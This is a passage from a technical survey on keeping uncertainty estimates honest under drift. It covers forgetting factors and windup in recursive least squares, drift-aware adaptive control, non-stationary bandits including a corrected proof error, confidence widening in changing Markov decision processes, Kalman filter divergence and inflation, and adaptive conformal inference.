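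Suppose a vehicle estimates one braking coefficient for dry roads and another for wet roads. After many wet stops, the wet coefficient has R = 100 and a half-width of 0.2. The weather then stays dry for 1,000 stops. With λ = 0.99, R for the wet coefficient falls to 0.004 and the half-width grows to about 30, even though no observation has contradicted the old estimate. The next wet stop then moves the estimate 99.6% of the way to a single noisy reading.

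A drift allowance of 0.001 per step would instead have increased the half-width from 0.2 to 1.2, and this increase of 1.0 is the most the coefficient could have changed. Forgetting multiplies the half-width by 1/√λ, or about 1.005, at each step. This also adds about 0.001 when the half-width is 0.2, but it adds more as the half-width grows.

Windup does not occur if the inputs are persistently exciting, meaning that every stretch of some fixed length provides at least a minimum amount of information in every direction. When a controller holds a system steady, the inputs often don't meet this condition. Engineers have also tried varying λ over time, resetting the covariance matrix periodically, and using a different forgetting factor for each parameter. These remedies work best when the designer knows in advance which directions the data will be informative about.

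### Forgetting only where there is new data

Directional forgetting reduces the weight of old information only in directions where new information replaces it. Lai and Bernstein's version, SIFt-RLS, has three stages at each step:

1. It removes the parts of φ that carry almost no information, meaning those whose singular values (a measure of strength) are below √ε. The designer chooses the threshold ε.
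2. It splits R into R∥ = Rφᵀ(φRφᵀ)⁻¹φR, which holds the information in the directions that φ tests, and the remainder R⊥. It multiplies only R∥ by λ.
3. It adds the new information, so R(k+1) = λR∥ + R⊥ + φᵀφ, and updates the estimate as before.

Lai and Bernstein prove that, even without persistent excitation, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix never exceeds the greater of (1 − λ)/ε and its initial value. If the inputs are bounded, the smallest eigenvalue also stays above a positive limit, so the estimate can always adapt. For fixed parameters and noise-free data, the estimation error is stable, and it converges to zero exponentially if the filtered inputs are persistently exciting.

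They tried SIFt-RLS on a problem with four changing parameters. The inputs tested the first two parameters for 400 steps, the other two for the next 400, and one combination of two parameters for the last 400. Recursive least squares without forgetting had the largest errors in the tested directions. Ordinary forgetting and three other published methods tracked the changes in those directions but had windup in the other directions. SIFt-RLS avoided both the large errors and the windup, as did a method that received the schedule of tested directions in advance. The guaranteed limit on the largest eigenvalue was 5,000 with these settings, but the actual value stayed near 1, so the guarantee can be very loose.

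Directional forgetting is a good remedy for windup, but it can make an agent overconfident about directions it has stopped testing. In the road example, the half-width for wet roads would stay at 0.2 through all 1,000 dry stops. If worn tyres changed the wet coefficient by 0.001 per stop, the true coefficient would end up five half-widths from the estimate. A limit on the covariance matrix keeps the set from growing too large but does not ensure coverage.

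*Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) analyses a broad family of forgetting methods when the parameters drift and the measurements are noisy. If the drift and the noise are bounded, the estimation error eventually stays within a fixed limit, whatever its starting value. This result again requires persistent excitation, so it does not cover the wet coefficient during a long dry spell.

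### A controller with a known limit on drift

In *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017) use drift enlargement in a controller with safety limits. They assume bounds on the disturbances and measurement noise, a fixed set Ω that always contains the parameters, and a known limit on how much the parameters can change in one step.

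For each past input φ(k), the controller solves a linear program to find ϑ(k), the largest change in predicted output that one step of drift could cause. If the drift limits are symmetric, the observation from step k then restricts the parameters H at step t to those that satisfy

|H·φ(k) − y(k)| ≤ ε + (t − k)·ϑ(k),

where ε is the combined bound on disturbance and noise. The uncertainty set is the intersection of these constraints with Ω. Each constraint loosens in proportion to its age and eventually stops excluding anything, so the controller loses little by keeping only a fixed number of the most recent ones. Dropping a constraint can only enlarge the set, so coverage still holds.

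The controller must also allow for future drift. It plans with sets that grow over the planning horizon and requires each plan to end in a steady state that is safe for everything in Ω. Tanaskovic and colleagues prove that if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the system never violates its limits.

An abrupt jump in the parameters violates the assumed drift limit. The set may then become empty, in which case the proposed remedy is to start again from Ω. But it may also stay non-empty while excluding the true parameters, and then the safety proof no longer applies. In the model y = θ + noise with a drift limit of 0.01 per step, suppose θ jumps by 0.3 and is otherwise constant. If the set doesn't become empty, it can exclude θ for up to 30 steps, by which time the old constraints have loosened enough to readmit it. With a limit of 0.001, this could take 300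 steps unless the controller drops the old constraints sooner. A tighter drift limit therefore improves precision in normal operation but can prolong the failure after a jump.

In a simulation of three connected water tanks, the controller kept all the water levels within their limits while the valve openings changed. A similar controller that used least squares with a forgetting factor of 0.9 was less cautious and violated the limits. The comparison supports robust planning as much as it supports enlarging the uncertainty set to allow for drift, because the least-squares controller planned with a single estimate instead of an uncertainty set.

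Enlarging the set to allow for drift requires a limit on the drift that is correct at every step, and a cautious limit keeps the set wide even during long periods of little change. An agent could instead enlarge its set only after its predictions fail.

### Forgetting as exploration in bandits

Growing uncertainty about untested options can help an optimistic bandit agent. If the delivery robot wrongly believes the shortcut is poor, forgetting gradually widens the shortcut's range until its upper end exceeds the main road's reward, and the robot tries the shortcut again. A robust robot would become even less willing to try it, because the lower end of the range would fall too.

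When the environment changes, the appropriate measure is dynamic regret, which compares the agent's reward with that of the best action in each round. Sliding-window UCB computes each arm's interval from only the latest observations. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) reports that this algorithm's regret is of order √(Υ·T·log T) when the mean rewards change abruptly Υ times in T rounds. This order applies when the differences between the arms' mean rewards are treated as fixed.

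In the worst case over those differences, sliding-window UCB does worse. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson, 2025) proves that its regret must be of order T^(2/3) for every choice of window, even if at most one change can occur. Other algorithms can get about √T on the same problems. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 compared with 1,000.

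The proof combines two kinds of problem. In one, nothing changes and two arms differ by only about 1/√τ, so an agent with window τ never has enough data to detect the difference and loses up to T/√τ in total. In the other, an arm changes and the old data in the window keep the agent on the wrong arm for a time proportional to τ. A window of about T^(2/3) balances the two losses, making both of order T^(2/3).

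### A mistake in the proofs for linear bandits

In a drifting linear bandit, the parameter θ_t changes from round to round. The variation budget is its total movement, or path length, P_T = Σ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu introduced a sliding-window version of LinUCB in 2019 and proved that no algorithm can in general have regret below order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3), where d is the number of features. Russac, Vernade and Cappé replaced the window with a forgetting factor in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019). Both papers reported regret that matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

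The proofs contained the same error, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, identified and corrected. It was also in the first version of their own paper. The error concerns the part of the estimation error that comes from drift,

V⁻¹·Σ x_s x_sᵀ(θ_s − θ_t),

where V is the usual matrix of past inputs. The original proofs claimed that the length of this vector is at most the total drift over the window. This seems plausible because the estimate is a kind of weighted average of past parameters, and with one feature it is true.

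With two features it can be false. Suppose the parameter θ is (1, 0), and the agent tries an arm with features (1, 0) and receives a reward of 1. The parameter then moves to (0, 0), and the agent tries an arm with features (1, 0.1) and receives 0. Ignoring noise and regularisation, the only θ that fits both rewards is (1, −10). The parameter moved by 1, but the estimate is wrong by about 10, because the change over time is fitted as a difference between two similar arms.

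The error was to treat V⁻¹A as symmetric, where A is the part of V that comes from the older data. V⁻¹A has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, but it can stretch some vectors by more than its largest eigenvalue. Zhao and colleagues constructed features for which the stretching factor grows at least as fast as 0.056·√H, where H is the number of rounds of data. In their calculations, the factor was 5.9 for 3,000 rounds and 18.5 for 30,000. They also proved that it never exceeds order √(dH).

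The extra factor of √H changes both the regret bound and the best memory length, H. Without it, drift would cause a loss of about H·P_T and noise a loss of about T/√H, so the best H would be (T/P_T)^(2/3), with total regret of order T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3). With it, the loss from drift becomes H^(3/2)·P_T, so the best H is √(T/P_T) and the regret is of order T^(3/4)·P_T^(1/4). For a million rounds and a path length of 1, the best memory falls from 10,000 rounds to 1,000, and the regret bound rises from 10,000 to about 32,000, ignoring constants and the number of features.

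Zhao and colleagues showed that restarting LinUCB every H rounds gives the same corrected guarantee. In their simulations of 50,000 rounds, periodic restarts and the sliding window did better than the forgetting factor when the parameter changed abruptly, but the forgetting factor did best when the parameter rotated gradually. This suggests that the choice of method should depend on the kind of change, even though the bounds are the same.

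### What later work has settled

Two papers confirm the correction. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found the same missing factor, and *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) also obtained the T^(3/4) rate from a correct analysis. The second paper showed that the original rate holds if the arms' features are orthogonal. In that case the old data about each direction stay separate, so the stretching in the two-feature example cannot happen.

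Windowed or discounted LinUCB may still achieve the better rate, because the counterexample only refutes a step in the proofs. For general arms, the best known guarantee for these algorithms still has the T^(3/4) rate. Russac and colleagues' discounted algorithm keeps a second matrix with squared weights, which nearly doubled its running time in Zhao and colleagues' tests. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* (2023) simplified the algorithm by removing the need for this matrix. The extended version by Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, uses only the standard confidence bound and gives a regret bound of order d^(3/4)·P_T^(1/4)·T^(3/4). With 100 features, this is a little over half the earlier bound, ignoring constants.

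Other algorithms do achieve the T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3) rate. If the set of arms is the same in every round and the agent knows P_T, periodically restarting an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards is enough. Wei and Luo's 2021 method, which restarts when it detects a change, achieves the rate for fixed arms even if the agent doesn't know P_T.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, extend the rate to arms that change from round to round. They divide time into blocks and treat the parameter as fixed at its starting value in each block. If no feature vector is longer than L, drift within a block can change any arm's mean reward by at most L times the path length of that block, so the drifting problem becomes a misspecified linear bandit with at most that much error.

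The agent can therefore use an algorithm that tolerates misspecification, such as the one by Foster and colleagues that runs copies tuned to different error sizes. In a block of n rounds with error ε, its regret is of order d√n + √d·n·ε. This avoids the extra √H because the loss depends on the error in the rewards, not on how far the estimated parameter is from the true one. With the best block length, the total is of order

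d√T + L^(1/3)·d^(5/6)·T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3),

apart from logarithms. The proof allows the available arms to depend on the agent's past actions, but the path of the parameter must be fixed in advance. A market that reacts to the agent's prices would violate this condition.

Hu and colleagues also need to know P_T to choose the block length. If P_T is unknown, the agent can treat several candidate lengths as the arms of a second bandit and learn which works best. For periodic restarts over a million rounds, about 11 candidates are enough, each twice as long as the one before. The agent must try poor lengths long enough to recognise them, which can add a loss of order T^(3/4). This loss exceeds the T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3) term when the path length is small. In problems with several states, forgetting alone can also fail because data from different periods may combine into a process that is much harder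 to navigate than any real one.

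## Extra-wide confidence sets for changing decision processes

In a bandit, an optimistic agent can usually handle drift by building its confidence sets from a sliding window of recent data. In *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) found that this method can fail in a changing Markov decision process, and that making the sets wider than the noise requires can fix it.

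The difficulty concerns the diameter, the measure of travel time in the regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues' UCRL2. Its exact definition is

D = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

D is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states.

A bandit has only one state, so travel time doesn't matter. If the mean rewards change by a total of v within the window, each estimate is within v of the current mean, apart from noise, and drift costs the agent at most about 2v per round. In a decision process, Cheung and colleagues bound the loss per step by about

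2·v_r + 4D·v_p + noise,

where v_r and v_p are the recent changes in rewards and transition probabilities. Here D is the diameter of some model in the agent's confidence set. The bound is therefore useful only if the set contains a model that is easy to navigate.

### Two routes that both look closed

Cheung and colleagues use a two-state example to show that the set may contain no such model. Suppose a delivery robot travels between two sites connected by routes A and B. Exactly one route is open at any time, and trying the closed one leaves the robot where it is. The diameter is always 1, because the open route takes the robot across in one step. The table covers a window of 400 steps.

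| Steps | Open route | Robot's site | Route it tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | B | 1 | A | Stays |
| 101 | A | 1 | A | Crosses to site 2 |
| 102–200 | A | 2 | B | Stays |
| 201–300 | B | 2 | A | Stays |
| 301 | A | 2 | A | Crosses to site 1 |
| 302–400 | A | 1 | B | Stays |

From each site, the robot has tried route A 101 times and crossed once, and has tried route B 99 times without crossing. Its estimated model therefore has a diameter of 101. Each route's estimate is a correct average over the steps when the robot tried that route, but the robot tried A and B at different steps. If the robot had sampled both routes evenly over the window, each would have seemed open half the time, and the estimated diameter would have been about 2.

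The confidence set makes up for this only while it is wide. For a run of a million steps, with the confidence formula given below, the set after this 400-step window excludes nothing. But if every period in the table were 100 times as long, the largest crossing probability in the set would be about 0.108, so every model in it would have a diameter of at least 9. The set would then exclude both of the real processes. More data in the same pattern would make the problem worse, because the smallest diameter in the set grows at least as fast as √(W/log W), where W is the window length.

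The example refutes the usual proof, but it doesn't show that a sliding-window agent must perform badly. Cheung and colleagues chose the robot's actions to produce the bad data, and an optimistic planner might have chosen differently. The usual method also has a guarantee if the process changes only a few times during the run. Most stretches of data then contain no change, and the proof can assume the maximum loss on the few that contain one. This argument doesn't work for gradual drift, which affects every stretch.

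### The algorithm

Cheung and colleagues' algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, combines UCRL2 with a sliding window and "confidence widening". It divides the run into episodes and follows one policy throughout each. An episode has four stages:

1. The agent counts how often it tried each action a in each state s during the last W steps. From these N trials it estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities p̂.
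2. It builds a confidence interval for each reward and keeps every transition distribution p for which ‖p − p̂‖₁ ≤ 2·√(2S·log(SAT/δ)/N) + η. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the length of the run, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The left side adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states.
3. It searches for the policy and model with the highest long-run average reward. The search repeatedly updates the value of each state, using the best action, the highest plausible reward and the most favourable plausible transition.
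4. It follows this policy until the step number is a multiple of W, or until it has tried some action in some state as often during the episode as in the W steps before it.

The only new part is η, which the agent adds to the width for transitions but not for rewards. Without η, the set is designed to contain the average of the past transition probabilities, weighted by when the agent took each action. As the two routes show, this average can differ greatly from every real process.

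### What the added width does

Moving 0.1 of probability from one next state to another changes the sum in stage 2 by 0.2. An added width of η therefore lets the planner move an extra η/2 of probability towards any chosen state. In the longer version of the two-route example, η = 0.2 raises the highest plausible crossing probability from 0.108 to 0.208 and lowers the smallest diameter from about 9 to about 5. An optimistic robot is then more likely to attempt a crossing, which gives it fresh data about the routes.

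The proof has two cases at the start of each episode. In the first, no transition distribution has differed from its current value by more than η during the window. The widened set then contains the current process, except with the permitted probability of failure, and so includes a model whose diameter is at most D_max, the largest diameter of any process in the run.

Otherwise, the set may miss the current process, but some transition distribution must have changed by more than η. The proof limits how often this can happen with two variation budgets:

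B_r = Σ max over (s, a) of |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|,

B_p = Σ max over (s, a) of ‖p_{t+1}(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁,

where both sums run over the whole run. Each switch between routes uses 2 units of B_p. Since every failure uses more than η of the budget, there can be at most B_p/η failures with separate windows. Each can spoil at most 2W steps, for a total of 2·B_p·W/η. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of budget for systems with continuous states.

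### The regret bound

Dynamic regret here compares the agent's reward at each step with the best long-run average reward that would be possible if the process stopped changing at that step. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, it is of order

B_p·W/η + B_r·W + D_max·(B_p·W + S·√A·T/√W + η·T).

The first term is the loss from windows in which the set may miss the current process, and a larger η reduces it. The last term, D_max·η·T, is the loss from planning with transitions that may be wrong by an extra η at every step. The terms with W alone come from old data, and the term with 1/√W comes from noise.

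Cheung and colleagues choose W = S^(2/3)·√A·√(T/(B_r + B_p)) and η = √(B_p·W/T), which gives

√A·S^(2/3)·D_max·T^(3/4)·(B_r + B_p)^(1/4).

For two states, two actions, a million steps and budgets of 1 each, the window is about 1,600 steps and η is about 0.04. The guarantee is weak in practice, since with ten states, five actions, a diameter of 10 and a total budget of 1, the bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 116 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

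*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020), by the same researchers, concludes that the tightest confidence set may not be enough for low dynamic regret. This goes against the usual advice to make an optimistic agent's set as small as coverage allows.

### Other ways to choose the width

Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, independently proposed widening the sets for both rewards and transitions. Their agent restarts in phases and widens its sets by the true variation within each phase, so that with high probability they contain every process that occurs in that phase. Its regret is of order D·S·√A·(B_r + B_p)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which grows more slowly with T than the regret of SWUCRL2-CW. But the agent must be given the variation in each phase in advance, while SWUCRL2-CW needs only the totals for the run.

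Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, attribute the T^(3/4) rate to using a fixed η. Their version starts each episode with η = 1/T and doubles it only until the optimistic model is easy enough to navigate, so it adds little width while the process is stable. The agent restarts if the total added width becomes too large. With the addition of tests for change, the agent achieves the T^(2/3) rate without knowing the budgets, provided it knows D_max.

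### Learning the window and the width

Cheung and colleagues' second algorithm, BORL (bandit over reinforcement learning), needs neither the budgets nor D_max. It divides the run into blocks of about 3·S^(2/3)·√(A·T) steps and restarts SWUCRL2-CW in each block with a pair (W, η) from a fixed list. A master algorithm, like the one in Foster and colleagues' method, learns which pair gives the highest total reward in a block.

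Each block begins in the state where the previous one ended, so a poor choice can also reduce the payoff of later pairs. The master algorithm must therefore work even when payoffs depend on its own past choices. Cheung and colleagues use an algorithm called EXP3.P.

The regret bound is the same as before, except that B_r + B_p + 1 replaces B_r + B_p. Because of the added 1, the bound grows like T^(3/4) even if nothing changes, whereas UCRL2's bound would grow like √T. The master also has few chances to learn. With two states, two actions and a million steps, the list contains 72 pairs but the run has only 149 blocks, about two for each pair.

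### The experiments

Cheung and colleagues tested both algorithms on a process with two states and two actions over 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 50 runs. One action always kept the agent in its current state, and the second switched its state with a probability that oscillated between 0.2 and 0.8. The rewards also oscillated. Each oscillation could be slow (about 14 cycles per run) or fast (about 177).

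SWUCRL2-CW, which was given the budgets, and BORL, which wasn't, were compared with ordinary UCRL2 and a version of UCRL2 that restarted every 292 steps. Both collected at least 20% more reward than either version of UCRL2 in three of the four combinations of speeds. With fast-changing transitions and slow-changing rewards, the advantage was 12%. BORL also collected more reward than SWUCRL2-CW in three of the four combinations.

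Cheung and colleagues credit confidence widening for the algorithms' robustness to changing transitions, but the experiments don't isolate its effect because they didn't include a sliding-window agent with η = 0. The same action also made the test process easy to navigate throughout, succeeding at least 20% of the time, so the failure in the two-route example could not occur.

### When no extra width is necessary

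The agent can set η to zero if, for every pair of states, some fixed action always leads from one to the other with probability at least ζ. The average transition probability across the agent's samples of that action is then also at least ζ, no matter when the agent collected them. With high probability, the ordinary confidence set therefore contains a model with a diameter of at most 1/ζ. Neither route in the robot example meets this condition, because each is sometimes closed.

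A shop's stock can meet it. Suppose a shop has room for S units, orders arrive at once, and every level of demand from 0 to S always has probability at least ζ. If the shop fills its shelves, it ends the day with s′ units whenever demand is S − s′, so it can reach any stock level in one day with probability at least ζ. The regret is then of order

(1/ζ)·(B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/3)·S·T^(2/3).

The shop doesn't need to know ζ, but a small value weakens the guarantee. With room for ten units, demand has 11 levels, so ζ is at most 1/11. If customers want exactly ten units on only 1% of days, 1/ζ is at least 100.

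This shop, unlike the one in Liang and colleagues' analysis, cannot observe demand it fails to meet, so it doesn't know the cost of its lost sales. Cheung and colleagues solve this by adding the lost-sales cost of the entire day's demand to the reward. The adjusted reward depends only on sales and stock, which the shop can observe. The adjustment is the same for every possible order on a given day, so it doesn't affect the regret.

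### The cost to a worst-case planner

Confidence widening is designed for optimistic agents, which benefit if the set contains even one easily navigated model. Adding models can never raise a worst-case planner's estimate of a policy's reward. In the longer two-route example, the set already includes a model in which neither route ever opens. Widening the set doesn't remove that model, so a worst-case planner would still expect every attempt to cross to fail.

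Widening can also make such a planner give up a good policy. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step by staying at site 1 and 1 per step by staying at site 2. Each attempt to cross from site 1 to site 2 earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.04, so crossing takes 25 steps on average. After that, the robot can earn 1 per step indefinitely. The process is fixed and the robot's estimates are exact.

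With η = 0.04, the planner must allow for 0.02 of probability moving in the wrong direction. In the worst case, an attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.02, and each step at site 2 sends the robot back with probability 0.02. The robot would then spend half its time at each site, at an average cost of 0.5 per step. The worst-case planner therefore stays at site 1, where the long-run cost is 0.4 per step. An optimistic planner with the same set would cross.

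Ortner and colleagues' analysis gives a general limit of Λ·η on how much widening can lower a policy's average reward, where Λ is the difference in expected total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst. In this example Λ is 25, so the limit is 1, while the actual reduction is 0.5. The reduction can therefore be large when good states are hard to reach. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the best average reward is 1 if a certain transition has positive probability and 1/2 if that probability is zero. A worst-case planner must plan for 1/2 if its set includes zero.

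Cheung and colleagues' choice of η doesn't guarantee the coverage for which a worst-case planner might accept this drawback. With the earlier values of W = 1,600, η = 0.04 and B_p = 1, the set could exclude the current process for up to about 80,000 of the million steps. An optimistic agent loses at most 1 unit of reward in each of those steps, but a planner that relies on its set for safety could have an accident in any of them. To keep the current process in the set, the planner must make η at least as large as the greatest change possible within a window. If it knows only that B_p = 1, it must set η to 1, which allows half the probability of every transition to move to the worst state.

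## Widening a set after its predictions miss

A planner without a reliable limit on change can compare each prediction with what happened and enlarge its set when the misses are too frequent or too large. Engineers who tracked satellites with the Kalman filter proposed this kind of feedback in the 1960s.

### How a Kalman filter diverges

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate x̂ and a variance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. In one dimension, each step has two parts:

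Predict: x̂⁻ = a·x̂ and P⁻ = a²·P + q.

Update: K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r), x̂ = x̂⁻ + K·(y − x̂⁻) and P = (1 − K)·P⁻.

Here a describes how the quantity evolves, y is the new measurement and r is the variance of the measurement noise. The process noise q is the variance of the changes the model doesn't predict. The gain K is the fraction of the prediction error that the filter adds to its estimate. The interval x̂ ± 1.96·√P serves as a 95% uncertainty set.

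As with the confidence ellipsoid, the interval's width doesn't depend on how well the model fits. Every update reduces P, and only the prediction step can increase it. If the prediction step adds too little, P keeps falling until it is far below r, and the filter may stop responding to new measurements, as *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) explains. Engineers call this filter divergence. *Adaptive Filtering* (Jazwinski and Bailie, 1967) describes it in orbit calculations, where very precise observations soon reduced the computed uncertainty below the errors in the model of the satellite's motion.

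An example in *UltimateKalman* (2022), a paper on filtering software, shows how process noise can help. The true quantity rises by 0.2 per step, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10. The filter's model omits this trend but includes random changes with a standard deviation of 1, so q = 1. The first three rows below show what would happen with q = 0 and no prior knowledge at the start. The error is the average lag behind the truth.

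| Filter | Gain | Computed standard deviation | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0, after 10 measurements | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| q = 0, after 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| q = 0, after 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 99.9 |
| q = 1, in the long run | 0.095 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

After 1,000 measurements, the next measurement is typically about 100 above the prediction of the filter with q = 0, yet the filter raises its estimate by only 0.1. The true value rises by 0.2 in the same step, so the filter falls further behind. With q = 1, the gain stops falling, much as it does with a forgetting factor, and the lag stays well inside the interval. But this works only if q is large enough. If the true value rose by 2 per step, the lag with q = 1 would be 19, or about six computed standard deviations.

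### Testing the prediction errors

The prediction error ν = y − x̂⁻ is called the innovation. If the model is right, ν averages zero and has variance P⁻ + r, so the normalised square ν²/(P⁻ + r) averages 1. A higher average suggests that the filter is overconfident.

A single innovation rarely shows whether the model is wrong. *DART Tutorial Section 12*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, illustrates the test with an innovation 4.714 times its expected size, which could come from model error or chance. With normal errors, chance would produce an innovation at least this large about once in 400,000 predictions. Most failures are less obvious. In the example with q = 0, the 95% interval typically excludes the truth after about 35 measurements. The normalised square still averages only 1.13 at that point because measurement noise accounts for most of each innovation. The average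 reaches 2 after about 100 measurements, and by then the estimate is nearly ten computed standard deviations from the truth.

Jazwinski and Bailie used the innovation to set q directly. When a = 1, their simplest rule is

q = ν² − (P + r) if this is positive, and q = 0 otherwise.

This value of q makes the observed innovation most probable. Suppose P = 1 and r = 100, as after 100 measurements in the example, and the next innovation is 15. The rule gives q = 225 − 101 = 124, which raises the gain from 0.01 to 0.56. Yet noise alone would produce an innovation of at least 15 in either direction about 14% of the time. Jazwinski and Bailie accept such mistakes because later measurements bring P down again, and they suggest an upper limit on q. That is reasonable for precise observations of an orbit, but the estimate would jump about with measurements this noisy.

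They rejected a Bayesian estimate of q because it would settle at a constant value, after which the residuals would start growing again. This is a good argument for continuing feedback, since a safeguard whose estimate stops changing can fail in the same way as the set it protects. However, they report no numerical results and concede that theory cannot predict how well the adaptive filter will perform.

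### Inflating weather ensembles

A global weather model has too many variables for a forecaster to store a full covariance matrix. An ensemble Kalman filter instead runs several dozen forecasts from slightly different starting points and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. The spread tends to be too small because the model is imperfect and a small ensemble estimates covariances poorly. Forecasters therefore use covariance inflation, which moves every forecast away from the ensemble mean so that the variance grows by a factor f.

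Adaptive inflation estimates f from the innovations. For a variable that the instruments measure directly, Gharamti, in *Adaptive Prior Inflation for Ensemble Filters*, gives the formula

f = (average of ν² − r)/P̂,

where P̂ is the variance of the ensemble. If P̂ = 1, r = 1 and the squared innovations average 5, then f = 4. The spread doubles, and the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

This calculation depends on the assumed measurement noise. If r were really 4, the same innovations would be consistent with f = 1, and quadrupling the variance would make the filter follow noise. Li, Kalnay and Miyoshi (2009) therefore estimate f and r together in *Simultaneous estimation of covariance inflation and observation errors*.

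A single observation also gives only a rough estimate of f. In one of Gharamti's examples, the estimate is about 0.02, which would almost eliminate the spread. His method combines this estimate with a prior centred on 1 and lowers the factor only to 0.90. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) adds variance only when the innovations, or the covariances between observed and unobserved variables, become too large. This rule keeps the filter's estimates bounded, which is a weaker guarantee than coverage.

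The measured benefits of adaptive inflation vary. *An adaptive covariance inflation error correction algorithm* (2007) reports results comparable to those from the best hand-tuned inflation in several small models, even with very large model error. Gharamti compared his method with an earlier adaptive one in a global atmosphere model, using 80 ensemble members and about six weeks of real observations. His method was about 10% better in the tropics and about the same in the Northern Hemisphere, where the older method inflated too much.

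Inflation can also fail. *High Dimensional Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2025) tested an inflation method with 30 ensemble members on a simulated system with 40 variables, 30 of them observed. The method diverged in 63% of runs with the correct model and in up to 86% with a wrong one. The paper's own methods, which did not rely on inflation alone, rarely diverged. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) found that ensembles in a realistic weather forecasting system were still overconfident, with a spread smaller than the actual error for both a physics-based model and a machine-learning model.

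Some common forms of inflation do not respond to misses. The method in *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) restores spread in proportion to how much the last update removed. This keeps the spread from collapsing, but if two updates remove equal amounts, the filter adds the same spread after both, even if one followed a good prediction and the other a bad one.

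*Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) widens its ensemble of unknown model parameters towards the initial relative spread when predictions miss badly and the ensemble has also collapsed. Requiring both conditions avoids widening an ensemble that is already broad, but it also leaves a collapsed ensemble narrow if its predictions happen to be right.

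### An adjustable miss rate

The innovation test needs a formula for how large the errors should be, whereas conformal prediction estimates this from past errors. To make a 90% prediction interval, the agent finds a distance that 90% of its past errors did not exceed and extends its new prediction by that distance on each side. The interval has the right coverage if the past and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, but drift violates this condition.

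Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the agent adjust the percentage. It aims for a miss rate α but builds each interval at a working level α_t, using the error size that a share 1 − α_t of past errors did not exceed. After each outcome it updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005.

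Suppose the past errors are evenly spread between 0 and 10, and from step 2 onwards every new error is larger than 10.

| Step | α_t | Half-width | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9.00 | 4 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 8.95 | 12 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 9.40 | 11 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 9.85 | 14 | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | 12 | Hit |

When α_t is negative, the interval is unlimited, so it contains every possible outcome. This lasts until step 11, when α_t returns to zero and the half-width is 10, the largest past error. If the agent never adds new errors to its list, it misses at step 11, gives nine unlimited intervals, misses again at step 21, and so on. Its long-run miss rate is exactly 10%, although every interval is either unlimited or wrong.

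In practice the agent keeps its list up to date, so the half-width itself adapts. Gibbs and Candès did this when they predicted the daily volatility of stocks, using errors from the last 1,250 trading days, a 90% target and γ = 0.005. With a fixed level, coverage over 500-day periods sometimes fell far below 90%, as it did for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would have if misses were independent, each with a 10% chance. They plotted four of the 12 stocks in the main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but reported that the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

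### Why the miss rate approaches its target

The proof works for any sequence of outcomes and any prediction model. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every possible outcome, so the next result must be a hit and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next result must be a miss and α_t falls. Since no step is larger than γ, α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

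α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ·Σ(α − err_t).

The left side is bounded, so dividing by γT gives

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

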